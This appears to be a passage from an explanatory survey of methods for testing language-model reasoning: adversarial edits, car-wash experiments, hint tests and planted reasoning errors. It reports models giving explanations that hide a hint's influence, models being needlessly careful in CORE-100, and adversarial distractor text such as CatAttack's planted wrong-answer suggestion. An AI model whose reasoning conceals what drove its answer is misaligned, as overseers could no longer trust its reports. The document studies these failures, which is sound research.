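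All 12 open-weight models lost accuracy. On GSM8K, Gemma-3-27B fell from 98.1% to 77.8% and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 85.9% to 36.0%. Some of the edits that caused errors look trivial. Gemma-2-27B was asked for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The correct answer is 27, but after the program changed "What is" to "What Is", the model answered 9 and described it as 3 cubed.

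Other edits changed the problem. In one original question, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that increase its value "by 150%". The house is then worth $200,000 and his profit is $70,000. The program replaced "by" with "to", which makes the house worth $120,000 and leaves him with a loss of $10,000. Gemma-3-27B answered $65,000, which is wrong for both versions, but *MSCR* presents the edit as a slight change to the same question.

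*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) added text before or after a question without changing the question itself. In its method, CatAttack, GPT-4o proposes an addition, criticises it for changing the meaning and revises it. Because reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, the search ran against DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without long reasoning. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one, and GPT-4o used the result to plan its next attempt, up to 20 times per question. The search found a failure on 574 (35%) of the 1,618 questions that DeepSeek V3 had first answered correctly.

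The typing-error search in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) differs in its third step. It calculates which words most affect the probability that the model will reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", without looking at the model's actual answer. It tries several errors in those words, such as a neighbouring key, a missing letter or an extra space, and keeps the one that makes this reply most likely. It then repeats the process to add more errors. The researchers have the model solve the problem only after the search is finished.

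With four such errors per question, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 27.1%. Four errors in random places lowered it only to 39.2%. This is good evidence that the choice of errors mattered, because both versions contained the same number of errors and the researchers did not select questions by whether the final answer was wrong. Only 1.3% of the edited words were numerals, so damaged numbers can explain little of the drop.

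### Whether failures carry over to other models

All three studies tested whether edits found on one model also cause failures in another. If they do, the first model's random mistakes cannot fully explain the failures.

| Search | Target model | Other model | Result for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues, four typing errors | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-33B | GSM8K accuracy fell from 38.2% to 26.4% |
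| Gan and colleagues, four typing errors | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 | Accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions fell from 88% to 84% |
| Rajeev and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 114 of the 574 edited questions led to a wrong answer |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-4o | GSM8K accuracy fell from 96.3% to 79.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | o3 | GSM8K accuracy fell from 97.4% to 81.5% |

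The result for Vicuna-33B is the clearest. Random typing errors lowered its accuracy by less than a point, so the errors chosen for Mistral-7B harmed both models. They affected GPT-4 much less.

CatAttack's 20% transfer rate to DeepSeek R1 is an overestimate. When people checked those 114 questions, only about 60% had kept their original meaning, and the model's answer was wrong on about 80% of these. That leaves roughly 55 of the 574 questions, or about 10%. R1 might also have failed some of them without the added text, since the search had selected questions on which DeepSeek V3 was unreliable.

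The search lowered Gemma-3-27B's own accuracy by 20.3 points, and the same questions lowered o3's by a surprisingly large 15.9. A strong reasoning model seems unlikely to share most of a much smaller model's difficulties with single words in school arithmetic. A likely alternative is that the edits damaged some questions. For example, a model that correctly calculated Josh's loss of $10,000 would be marked wrong under the original answer key. Such damage would also explain why accuracy fell by almost the same amount for o3 and GPT-4o. Having people solve the edited questions that o3 failed would show whether the questions were damaged.

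These three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how far such failures carry over to current systems.

### What a search cannot count

A search can prove that a failure exists. In one CatAttack example, R1 was asked for the length of one side of a triangle, which is 61. The researchers added "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" to the problem. R1 mistakenly concluded that 94 was the only possible length, found that this led to contradictions, and then answered 175, explaining that the problem suggested a number around there. Because the wrong answer matches the suggestion, it is informative, as Hans's fourteen taps were. It shows one way that a reasoning model can go wrong, but not how often it does.

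As with Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, the number of failures that a search finds depends heavily on how many times it tries. Suppose that a model answers each variant of a question correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, and that the edits have no effect. The chance that it gets all 50 variants right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The search would therefore "break" about 64% of questions, even though asking each question once would give a wrong answer only 2% of the time. In the terms used earlier, the search measures 1 − pass^50.

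Fifty tries is not many for a search over words, because trying two replacements for each of the 35 words in the problem about Josh's house would already take 70. Gemma-3-27B also generated its answers partly at random in these tests. If it made a mistake on 0.5% of its attempts at problems it could normally solve, 50 attempts at each problem would produce at least one wrong answer on 22% of them, about as many as the search by Sun and colleagues broke. They repeated the whole experiment three times with very similar results, but this does not rule out chance, because random mistakes would also break about the same number of problems each time.

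Similarly, if a model had a 2% chance of error on each of 20 attempts, CatAttack's search would break 33% of questions even if the added text had no effect. Rajeev and colleagues found 35%. The text may still have had an effect, which a tester could measure by giving the model each unedited question 20 times and counting how many it failed at least once.

Rajeev and colleagues did measure ordinary variation when they tested three of the added sentences on 225 new problems. They report that R1's error rate tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%. But the higher figure counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to an error. Three independent attempts with a 1.5% error rate would give

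1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%,

so the tripling could come entirely from having three chances to fail. The results for individual sentences are more useful. Suggesting a wrong answer doubled R1's error rate, and advice about saving money multiplied it by 1.7. A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, the best known of the three, appears to have made no difference to R1. Even a doubling means only about three extra errors in 225 problems.

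### Why failures disappear on a rerun

Filtering a pool has a similar problem, even if the model sees each question only once. Take 1,000 questions, of which a model always fails 20 and fails each of the other 980 at random 5% of the time. The expected number of failures is

20 + 980 × 0.05 = 69.

If a tester keeps these 69 questions as a test set, the model starts with a score of zero. On a rerun, it will fail the same 20 again and about 5% of the other 49, or about 22 questions in all. Its score rises to about 67%, although the model has not changed. This is regression to the mean. When questions are selected partly because the model failed them by chance, its score on them tends to rise on the next run.

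The 20 persistent failures may also come from errors in the answer key, since a model that solves a problem correctly will fail every time if the key is wrong. Faulty questions make up a larger share of a better model's failures, because the model makes fewer mistakes of its own while the number of faulty questions stays the same. If a pool contains 20 faulty questions, they account for one sixth of the failures of a model that gets 100 other questions wrong, but two thirds for a model that gets only 10 others wrong.

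Phang and colleagues found signs of this in real data. Five people had labelled each MNLI test question, so the researchers could measure how much the labels agreed. The stronger the target model, the lower the agreement on the questions that survived filtering. Some of these questions may be difficult but clear, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Either way, the comparison between models depends heavily on the questions that people dispute most.

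### Unfair comparisons between models

A test set selected for one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose that model A fails 100 questions in a pool of 1,000 and model B fails 150, including 60 that A also fails. A scores 90% on the full pool and B scores 85%. But on the 100 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 40%.

Random mistakes, which would disappear on a rerun, are only part of the reason. The test also contains A's lasting weaknesses but leaves out those that only B has. The results of Nie and colleagues show how this affects related models. The table compares BERT and RoBERTa after the same training on older inference data.

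| Model | MNLI (%) | Round 1, written against BERT (%) | Round 2, written against RoBERTa (%) | Round 3, written against RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

BERT necessarily scored zero in round 1, because the set consists of questions it got wrong. RoBERTa is the better model on MNLI but does worse than BERT in rounds 2 and 3. The round 2 gap could be chance, but the round 3 gap is too large for that. The targets in those rounds were RoBERTa models with additional training, so the disadvantage extends to a model related to the target. Both models also scored below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that BERT shares some of RoBERTa's weaknesses.

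Phang and colleagues found the same pattern with filtering. They trained the tested models separately from the target models, so no model was tested on questions selected from its own past mistakes. Nearly every model still fell several places in the ranking when the target had the same pretrained base, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of target. On MNLI, filtering with strong models left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places.

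Bowman and Dahl argue that building a test from questions a target model fails gives developers a bad incentive. A new model can beat the target by making fewer mistakes or by making different ones, because the test leaves out questions the target solved, including those the new model would fail. They point out that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the target's training data. Filtering can also remove whole skills from a test. If the target handles negation well, for example, few questions about negation will remain, and a new model that handles it badly will lose almost no points. Bowman and Dahl conclude that selecting questions current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

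### The case for adversarial collection

Nie and colleagues collected questions this way because models were quickly reaching top scores on ordinary benchmarks, while people could still easily find questions that fooled them. A test that people extend whenever models improve can stay difficult for longer. People also notice weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a fixed list of edits.

The selected questions are also difficult for models other than the target. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger targets generally lowered the scores of all but the weakest models. The three rounds of Adversarial NLI were also hard for models that were not used to collect them, although the largest DeBERTa models, among the strongest tested, did better than chance. Because only a few such human-written sets existed, the researchers were cautious about how much human collection disadvantages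 the target.

Adversarial collection also finds failures more efficiently than random sampling. If a model fails 1% of ordinary questions, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 failures, too few to show what they have in common. A search can find hundreds. This helps people who want to repair a model, since they need examples of the fault more than an estimate of its frequency.

The effort needed to find a failure can itself be a useful measure. In Adversarial NLI, writers needed an average of 3.4 tries per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the second, while the confirmed error rate fell from 18.3% to 8.1%. Unlike a count of failures alone, these figures include attempts that did not fool the model. Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions in which people try to find valid failures in several systems and the organisers compare how hard the failures were to find. For a fair comparison,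 each system should face equally skilled people with the same number of tries.

### Better ways to select and score

Fresh reruns are the simplest remedy for random failures. In the pool of 1,000, a tester who keeps only questions that the model fails three times in a row will keep all 20 persistent failures and, on average,

980 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.12

of the others. This is cheap, because only 69 questions need a second attempt and about 22 a third. For a search over edits, the tester should rerun both the edited question and the original. If the model fails both equally often, the edit did not cause the failure. Reruns do not reveal a faulty answer key or an edit that changed the meaning, so people still have to check the questions that remain.

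Using several target models reduces the bias against any one of them. Phang and colleagues suggest combining different targets during filtering, or weighting the questions each one selects. They note that this would take more resources and could still select disputed questions. They also recommend against using a target's own score to measure a set's difficulty. If A, B and C are all targets, a tester could score A only on questions selected with B and C, and do the same for the other two. A model from the same family as one of the targets would still be at a disadvantage.

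Neither remedy shows how common the failures are. To estimate that, the tester needs a random sample of questions, set aside before the search begins, and must count every result. To measure the effect of edits, the tester can draw one random edit for each sampled question from the same source that the search uses. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 questions from a large pool of the same kind would give an error rate of about 6.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5.3% to 8.5%.

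Random samples become less useful as failures become rarer. Bowman and Dahl estimate that distinguishing 98% accuracy from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as distinguishing 80% from 81%. Just collecting the same number of errors takes ten times as many questions at 98% accuracy as at 80%. A tester with a limited budget may therefore have to search for a strong model's rare failures to learn what they look like, and accept a fairly imprecise estimate of how often they occur.

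## Experiments that identify which cue a model used

A search can find questions that a model gets wrong, but it does not show which feature of a question misled it. To find out, testers remove or change one feature at a time, as Pfungst did when he put blinders on Hans. The best-studied recent case is a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Somebody wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there, but most models recommended walking.

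A few stronger models passed informal trials at the time. The company Opper gave the question to 53 models, each of which had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, a Hacker News post by felix089, reports that eleven models were right on a single run, but only five of them were consistently right over ten runs. It also reports that GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, so GPT-5 could easily have passed a single trial.

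The short distance is a likely cause of the error, since it is normally a reason to walk. But a model could also fail because it does not know that the car must be at the car wash, or because it recommends walking whenever possible. These explanations predict different responses to edits.

### Removing the distance and changing the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested seven open-weight models on a version of the question with the car wash 100 m away. They did not let the models write a reply. They added "Final:" after the question and calculated how probable each model considered "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is the log-odds

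s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1 for walking, and −2.4 means about 11 to 1 for driving. The score can show an edit's effect even when the answer stays the same. Computing it involves no random choice of words, so repeated runs give the same score and only the phrasing changes it.

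Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six. The researchers also asked about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 m away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 m away. Across the three scenarios, the six failing models favoured driving on 9 of 108 prompts, and GPT-OSS-120B did so on 16 of 18.

To see what the models were responding to, Li and colleagues replaced either the distance or the goal in three ways.

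| Replacement | Distance: "just 100m away from my home" | Goal: "get my car washed" |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | A blank line | A blank line |
| Vaguer phrase | "not far from my home" | "take care of something" |
| Contradiction | "100km away from my home" | "buy a coffee" |

All three changes to the distance moved every model towards driving. Changes to the goal mostly had smaller effects, in no consistent direction. This suggests that the distance mattered more, but the ratio of the two effects depends on the replacement. For Qwen3-8B, contradicting the distance had 38 times the effect of contradicting the goal, while the ratio was 8 with vaguer phrases. For GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio was 4.2 with contradictions and 0.5 with vaguer phrases, so the goal mattered more when the phrases were vaguer.

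The replacements differ in strength. A distance of 100 km is extreme, while "not far from my home" still suggests a short walk. Changing the goal to "buy a coffee" also makes the question strange if the next sentence still describes a car wash, and the model may be responding partly to that strangeness. Li and colleagues therefore treat these results as only a rough indication and base their conclusions on a second experiment that needs no replacement text.

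### Sweeping the distance

In that experiment, the researchers varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 m to 100 km. As a control, they did the same with a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near and driving if it is far. A model that relies only on distance should give similar scores for both destinations, while a model that accounts for the requirement should favour driving to the car wash at every distance.

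| Model | Average score, car wash at 100 m | Favours driving to the car wash from | Favours driving to the coffee shop from | Average gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 500 m | 3 km | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 200 m | 1 km | −4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 3 km | Never | −2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
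| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

Six models switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 m and 3 km. The car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance, so this is strong evidence that the distance decided their answers. But the goal also had an effect. Every model switched to driving sooner for the car wash than for coffee. Li and colleagues summarise the pattern as

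s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving. In their view, the requirement is one influence among others and does not settle the matter.

Such a shift changes the answer only if it outweighs the model's preference for walking. At 10 m, Qwen3.5-27B scored +6.1 for coffee and +2.4 for the car wash. Counting only the two words, its probability of walking fell from 99.8% to 92%. GPT-OSS-120B's score moved slightly less, from +0.9 to −2.1, but its probability of walking fell from 71% to 11%. A tester who recorded only the answers would conclude that the second model understood the requirement and see no sign that the first did.

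The claim that the shift is roughly constant is less secure. Li and colleagues support it with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves, but a correlation shows only that the curves rise and fall together. It would be perfect even if the car-wash curve were a tenth as steep. At 10 m, Qwen3-8B scored 13.8 for coffee and 5.0 for the car wash, a gap of 8.8, compared with an average gap of 4.9 over all distances. For this model, the goal had a larger effect when the destination was near. A tester can measure such an interaction with four prompts:

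[s(car wash, near) − s(coffee, near)] − [s(car wash, far) − s(coffee, far)].

If the result is zero, the effects of goal and distance are additive. Otherwise, the effect of the goal depends on the distance, so no single number describes it.

The researchers also expect a model that applies the requirement to have a flat car-wash curve. This may be too strict, because at 100 km the distance is also a good reason to drive, so a model that applied the requirement throughout could still become more confident. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, as it should. Li and colleagues attribute this to its weak preference for walking, which was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 m away. Another of their tests supports this explanation. They had 14 models write free answers to everyday questions, and on the questions that required an object to be at the destination, GPT-OSS-120B was right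 only 31.7% of the time, compared with an average of 61.5%.

The control is flawed because the car-wash question mentions a car and the coffee question does not. The word "car" alone might make "drive" more likely, so part of the shift could come from word association. Asking about buying a gift card at the car wash would be a better control, because it keeps the destination and removes only the need to bring the car.

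### Pairs that differ in one detail

Li and colleagues used controls of this kind in CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday choices. Each comes in two versions that differ by a small edit. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces something too heavy to carry with something a person can carry, and the best choice changes with it. Ten models answered each version seven times. If p(present) is how often a model chooses the option that meets the requirement when there is one, and p(absent) is how often it chooses that same option when there is none, its selectivity is

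S = p(present) − p(absent).

A model that always makes the careful choice would be right every time when the requirement is present, but its selectivity would be zero.

| Model | Careful choice, requirement present | Careful choice, requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
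| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

All ten models were needlessly careful more often than they missed a real requirement. The people who checked the scenarios made the careful choice in 10% of the cases where it was unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 19 scenarios it usually acted as if there were one when there wasn't. Some of its correct answers may therefore come from general caution.

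Questions like the car wash one were still the hardest. GPT-5.4 made the right choice in 47% of its answers when an object had to be at the destination. The models chose driving 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

The researchers also tested whether stating the requirement would help. They added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" to some prompts, and an irrelevant clause of similar length in the same position, such as "the couch has a light gray fabric cover", to others. The useful clause raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of correct choices by 16 points more than the irrelevant one, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 points more. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference. These models could evidently use the requirement in some cases where they had failed to infer it.

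Marking can also introduce a misleading cue. Li and colleagues told a judge model about the requirement and had it mark answers to both versions of each question. It rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to questions without the requirement. When the same judge was given only the question, the right answer and the reply, it made no mistakes on the full sample of 480.

### Prompts that change the answer

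Testers can also keep the question the same and change the instructions around it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) compared six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials each. Some prompts asked for an answer in the STAR format (Situation, Task, Action and Result).

| Instructions added to the 100 m question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
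| Adviser, plus facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

The difference between 6 and 17 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the last three rows are too close to rank. For 17 successes out of 20, the 95% interval is about 64% to 95%. Jo attributes a 5-point gain to the further background, but there was only one trial.

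With STAR alone, the model described the "Task" mainly in terms of the car in all 17 successes, for example as getting the car to the car wash, and in terms of the person in all three failures. Jo concludes that putting the goal into words brought out the hidden requirement. This is plausible, but a model that was already going to recommend driving might be more likely to describe the task that way. A tester could settle this by writing the "Task" line for the model and varying only its subject.

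Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the STAR test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model was right in all 20 trials and in 100 further trials. With STAR inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product, it was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. In one reply, it first answered "Walk" and then worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo attributes the failures to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before reasoning.

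That reply fits the explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the long prompt also gave the model a different role and many other instructions. Removing only the instructions to answer first would be a cleaner test. None of the three conditions included the bare question, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 depended on STAR.

Both studies used a single question whose right answer is always "drive", so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have scored 100%. Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three prompts on both versions of their paired questions, with four models. After correction for multiple tests, selectivity improved significantly in only one of the 12 comparisons, by 4 points. When they asked GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first, it identified real requirements about as often as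 before but was needlessly careful 5 points more often. They did not test STAR, though one of their prompts similarly asked the model to break the goal into steps.

### Noticing a problem and going ahead anyway

A model may also recognise the requirement and still give the wrong advice. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out as described, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, identified the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 8.8%.

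The researchers rewrote and selected the requests until a strong model failed them, so these figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. The models also did worse on requests that contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that salient details distract models from unstated requirements. But they compared different requests, which may also differ in length and difficulty. Adding numbers to the same request would be a better test.

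Their marking separates replies that never mention the problem from replies that mention it and go ahead. They report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem and Claude Opus 4.7 53.1%, but these percentages leave out replies in which the model recognised the problem and declined. When those replies are included, the published rates imply that GLM-5.1 went ahead about 56% of the time when it recognised the problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 17%.

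To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues retested four of the models on the cases in which they had noticed the problem but complied. The new prompts either pointed out the problem or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. In both conditions, each of the four models answered more than 90% of these cases correctly. The researchers conclude that the task's framing suppresses knowledge the models already have.

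This conclusion is well supported only for the cases they selected. In those, the model had already shown that it knew about the problem, so it could be expected to state the fact when asked directly. The experiment left out the replies that never mentioned the problem, where the model might have lacked the knowledge. Jo has a little evidence on such failures. When the model had recommended walking in response to the bare question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 trials. That follow-up nearly gives the answer away, but the model could at least use the requirement once it was pointed out.

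### Hints and whether the reasoning admits them

In the car-wash experiments, testers infer which cue the model used from changes in its answer. Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, might be simpler. Hint-insertion tests check whether that reasoning can be trusted. The tester asks a question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to B when the hint is present, the hint probably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the model reports that influence in its reasoning.

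Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2023 by introducing biases that pushed models towards wrong answers. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with hints. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

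Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used twelve kinds of hint, including the user's opinion, an outside authority and a fake answer key. They reduced every question to two options, so any change of answer was either towards the hint or away from it. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the six kinds of hint used for training changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers, while the six kept for testing changed 16%.

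A second model, the monitor, read each chain of thought and predicted what the first model would have answered without the hint. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If hints change 16% of answers, a monitor that always predicts "no change" is right 84% of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts therefore used

G = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised).

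The monitor that never reports an influence scores zero, and so does one that always reports it.

Their training method rewards reasoning that lets the monitor predict correctly. When the reasoning doesn't, the model rewrites it to state that the hint affected the answer, and is then trained on the new version. The method raised the monitor's score by about 35 points. It discourages the model from hiding that it followed a hint, but not from following one. The improvement did not extend to hints against an answer, so the model may have learned to report certain kinds of influence without learning to describe its reasons in general.

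A model can mention a hint without depending on it, so *Lie to Me* (2026) has three judge models decide whether the chain of thought shows that the hint was a reason for the answer. The judges must answer "no" if the model mentions the hint only to dismiss it or check it independently. This is stricter than searching for a mention, but the judges see only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning and would miss a hint that the model mentions only after that.

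A model could also cite a hint as a reason when the hint made no difference, for example if it would have chosen B anyway. The tester can detect this by comparing answers with and without the hint, but not by reading what the model wrote. As with any flip rate, the tester also needs to repeat the question without the hint to see how often the model switches to B by chance.

### Wrong steps in the reasoning

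Testers can also alter a model's written reasoning. If the model depends on its written steps, an error in one of them should affect what follows, unless the model corrects it.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K arithmetic problem and asked them to finish it. They compared correct beginnings with altered ones, using 100 problems for each kind of alteration. A wrong calculation lowered accuracy the most, by 18 points on average.

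| Model | Accuracy after correct steps (%) | Accuracy after a wrong calculation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half. In the altered solution, his total before giving any away was 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. In another problem, the altered solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo and corrected it. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution and recalculated correctly, but did not identify the wrong step.

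GPT-5.2's drop of 7 points is small but probably real. It failed only one problem after correct steps, so it can have gained at most one. The drop therefore comes from either seven losses and no gains or eight losses and one gain, and the paired test gives p < 0.04 in both cases.

The other alterations are harder to interpret. Changing the units lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, but some questions didn't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds instead of minutes could be correct. Adding a false claim by "the problem author" lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it by 0.4. But in some published examples of both, the altered text contains the right answer. A model could answer those questions correctly by copying, so these small drops are weak evidence that models can ignore distractions while reasoning.

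*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) used a similar intervention to test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, programming and law. The researchers placed this reasoning at the start of each of 12 open-weight models' thinking sections and had the model continue from there. A judge model recorded which answer each part of the output supported. The researchers used only cases in which the planted reasoning supported a different answer from the model's original reasoning.

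By their definition, a model's reasoning is faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

1. In the original output, the reasoning and the answer agree, or the model explains why they differ.
2. The same is true after the researchers plant the flawed reasoning.
3. The planted reasoning changes the conclusion of the model's new reasoning or its final answer.

The models failed at least one of the three conditions in 49.7% of cases. They met all three in 24% of programming cases, 28% in mathematics and 70% in law. Qwen3-32B had the highest overall score, at 73%, and gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5%. Most failures involved the second condition. For example, a model would continue from the planted error and then, without explanation, give an answer that contradicted it.

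The third condition makes the score difficult to interpret. Suppose a model points out the planted mistake, corrects it and returns to its original answer. The published formula classifies this as unfaithful because neither the model's conclusion nor its answer has changed. A model that accepts the mistake and confidently gives the wrong answer can meet all three conditions. Aravindan and Kejriwal would count the first model as robust and the second as having failed.

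A low RFEval score therefore does not necessarily indicate bad reasoning. Han and colleagues suggest that scores are low in mathematics and programming because a solver has to correct any error to finish, and models often do so silently. Silent correction could also explain another of their findings. Training models with rewards for correct final answers, after they had learned from worked examples, lowered the score from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. The models may have become less faithful, better at ignoring a wrong step, or both. Reporting open corrections, silent corrections and accepted errors separately would distinguish these possibilities.

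The planted text also comes from another model, so a model may respond to it differently than it would to its own mistake. Han and colleagues found this problem with closed models, which often treated the inserted reasoning as something the user had written.

### Changing a model's internal activity

A researcher with access to a model's internal workings can also alter the activity between input and output. Zhu and colleagues did this with typing errors, and Qu and Gomes with distractor clauses. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes the common method of activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and records its activity on both. The model then processes the second input again, but at one chosen place the researcher substitutes the activity from the first. If M is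 some measure of the output, the effect of the patch is

M(second input with the patch) − M(second input alone).

A large effect means the activity at that place carries information that affects the output. The researcher has to repeat the procedure for every place of interest, which takes a lot of computation in a large model.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot-control models that receive an image and an instruction, and that sometimes follow a visual cue when the instruction calls for something else. The researchers removed particular streams of information inside the models and measured whether the internal state moved towards the cue or away from it. Removing visual information in the early layers moved the state away from the cue, so this information had been pushing the models towards it. In later layers, language information could move the state back towards the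 instruction. This correction was strongest in the SmolVLA model, and weak or reversed in the models most prone to following the cue.

The authors also compared the two influences directly. They kept the image fixed and changed the instruction, which gave an effect S_L. Then they kept the instruction fixed and changed the visual cue, which gave S_V. The relative influence of language is

|S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|).

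If changing the instruction moves the internal state by 3 units and changing the visual cue moves it by 1, language has a share of 0.75. A model that relies entirely on the visual cue has a language share near zero.

An observer could not tell from the robot's behaviour alone whether it had missed the instruction or registered it too weakly. The same uncertainty applies to the car wash. The distance sweeps suggest that the goal does influence the models' answers, but too weakly, and Li and colleagues propose patching on their paired questions as a next step. A researcher could, for instance, copy the model's internal activity from the "couch" version into the "lamp" version. Suppose the model scores +4 for carrying the lamp and −2 for carrying the couch, and a patch at one place lowers the lamp's score to −1. The activity copied at that place would then be enough to produce five sixths of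 the difference between the two versions.

Even then, the patch may transfer information about more than the couch's weight, such as its size, its price or how people usually transport furniture. Patching with activity from other objects, such as a small but very heavy safe and a large but light cardboard box, would help show which of these the model used.

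## The same tests given to people

A model's failure on an edited question shows that it does not reason only if anything capable of reasoning would pass. Researchers can test this assumption by giving the same questions to people. If people fail too, the model's failure alone cannot show that it lacks reasoning. If people pass, the result is less decisive, because the model may have failed for a reason unrelated to reasoning, such as trouble reading individual letters.

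### Content effects in human logic

How people reason about a problem depends on its subject. In a task the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. To check the rule, a person has to turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. But when the rule is that beer drinkers must be over a certain age, most correctly check the beer drinker and the underage person.

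The abstract and beer versions of the Wason selection task both use a rule of the form "if P, then Q", and the solver has to check the cases of P and of not-Q. People solve the beer version more often, which psychologists call a content effect. By a strict standard, someone who solves only the beer version has failed an answer-preserving edit. But the two versions are not perfectly matched, because people already know what breaking a drinking law looks like.

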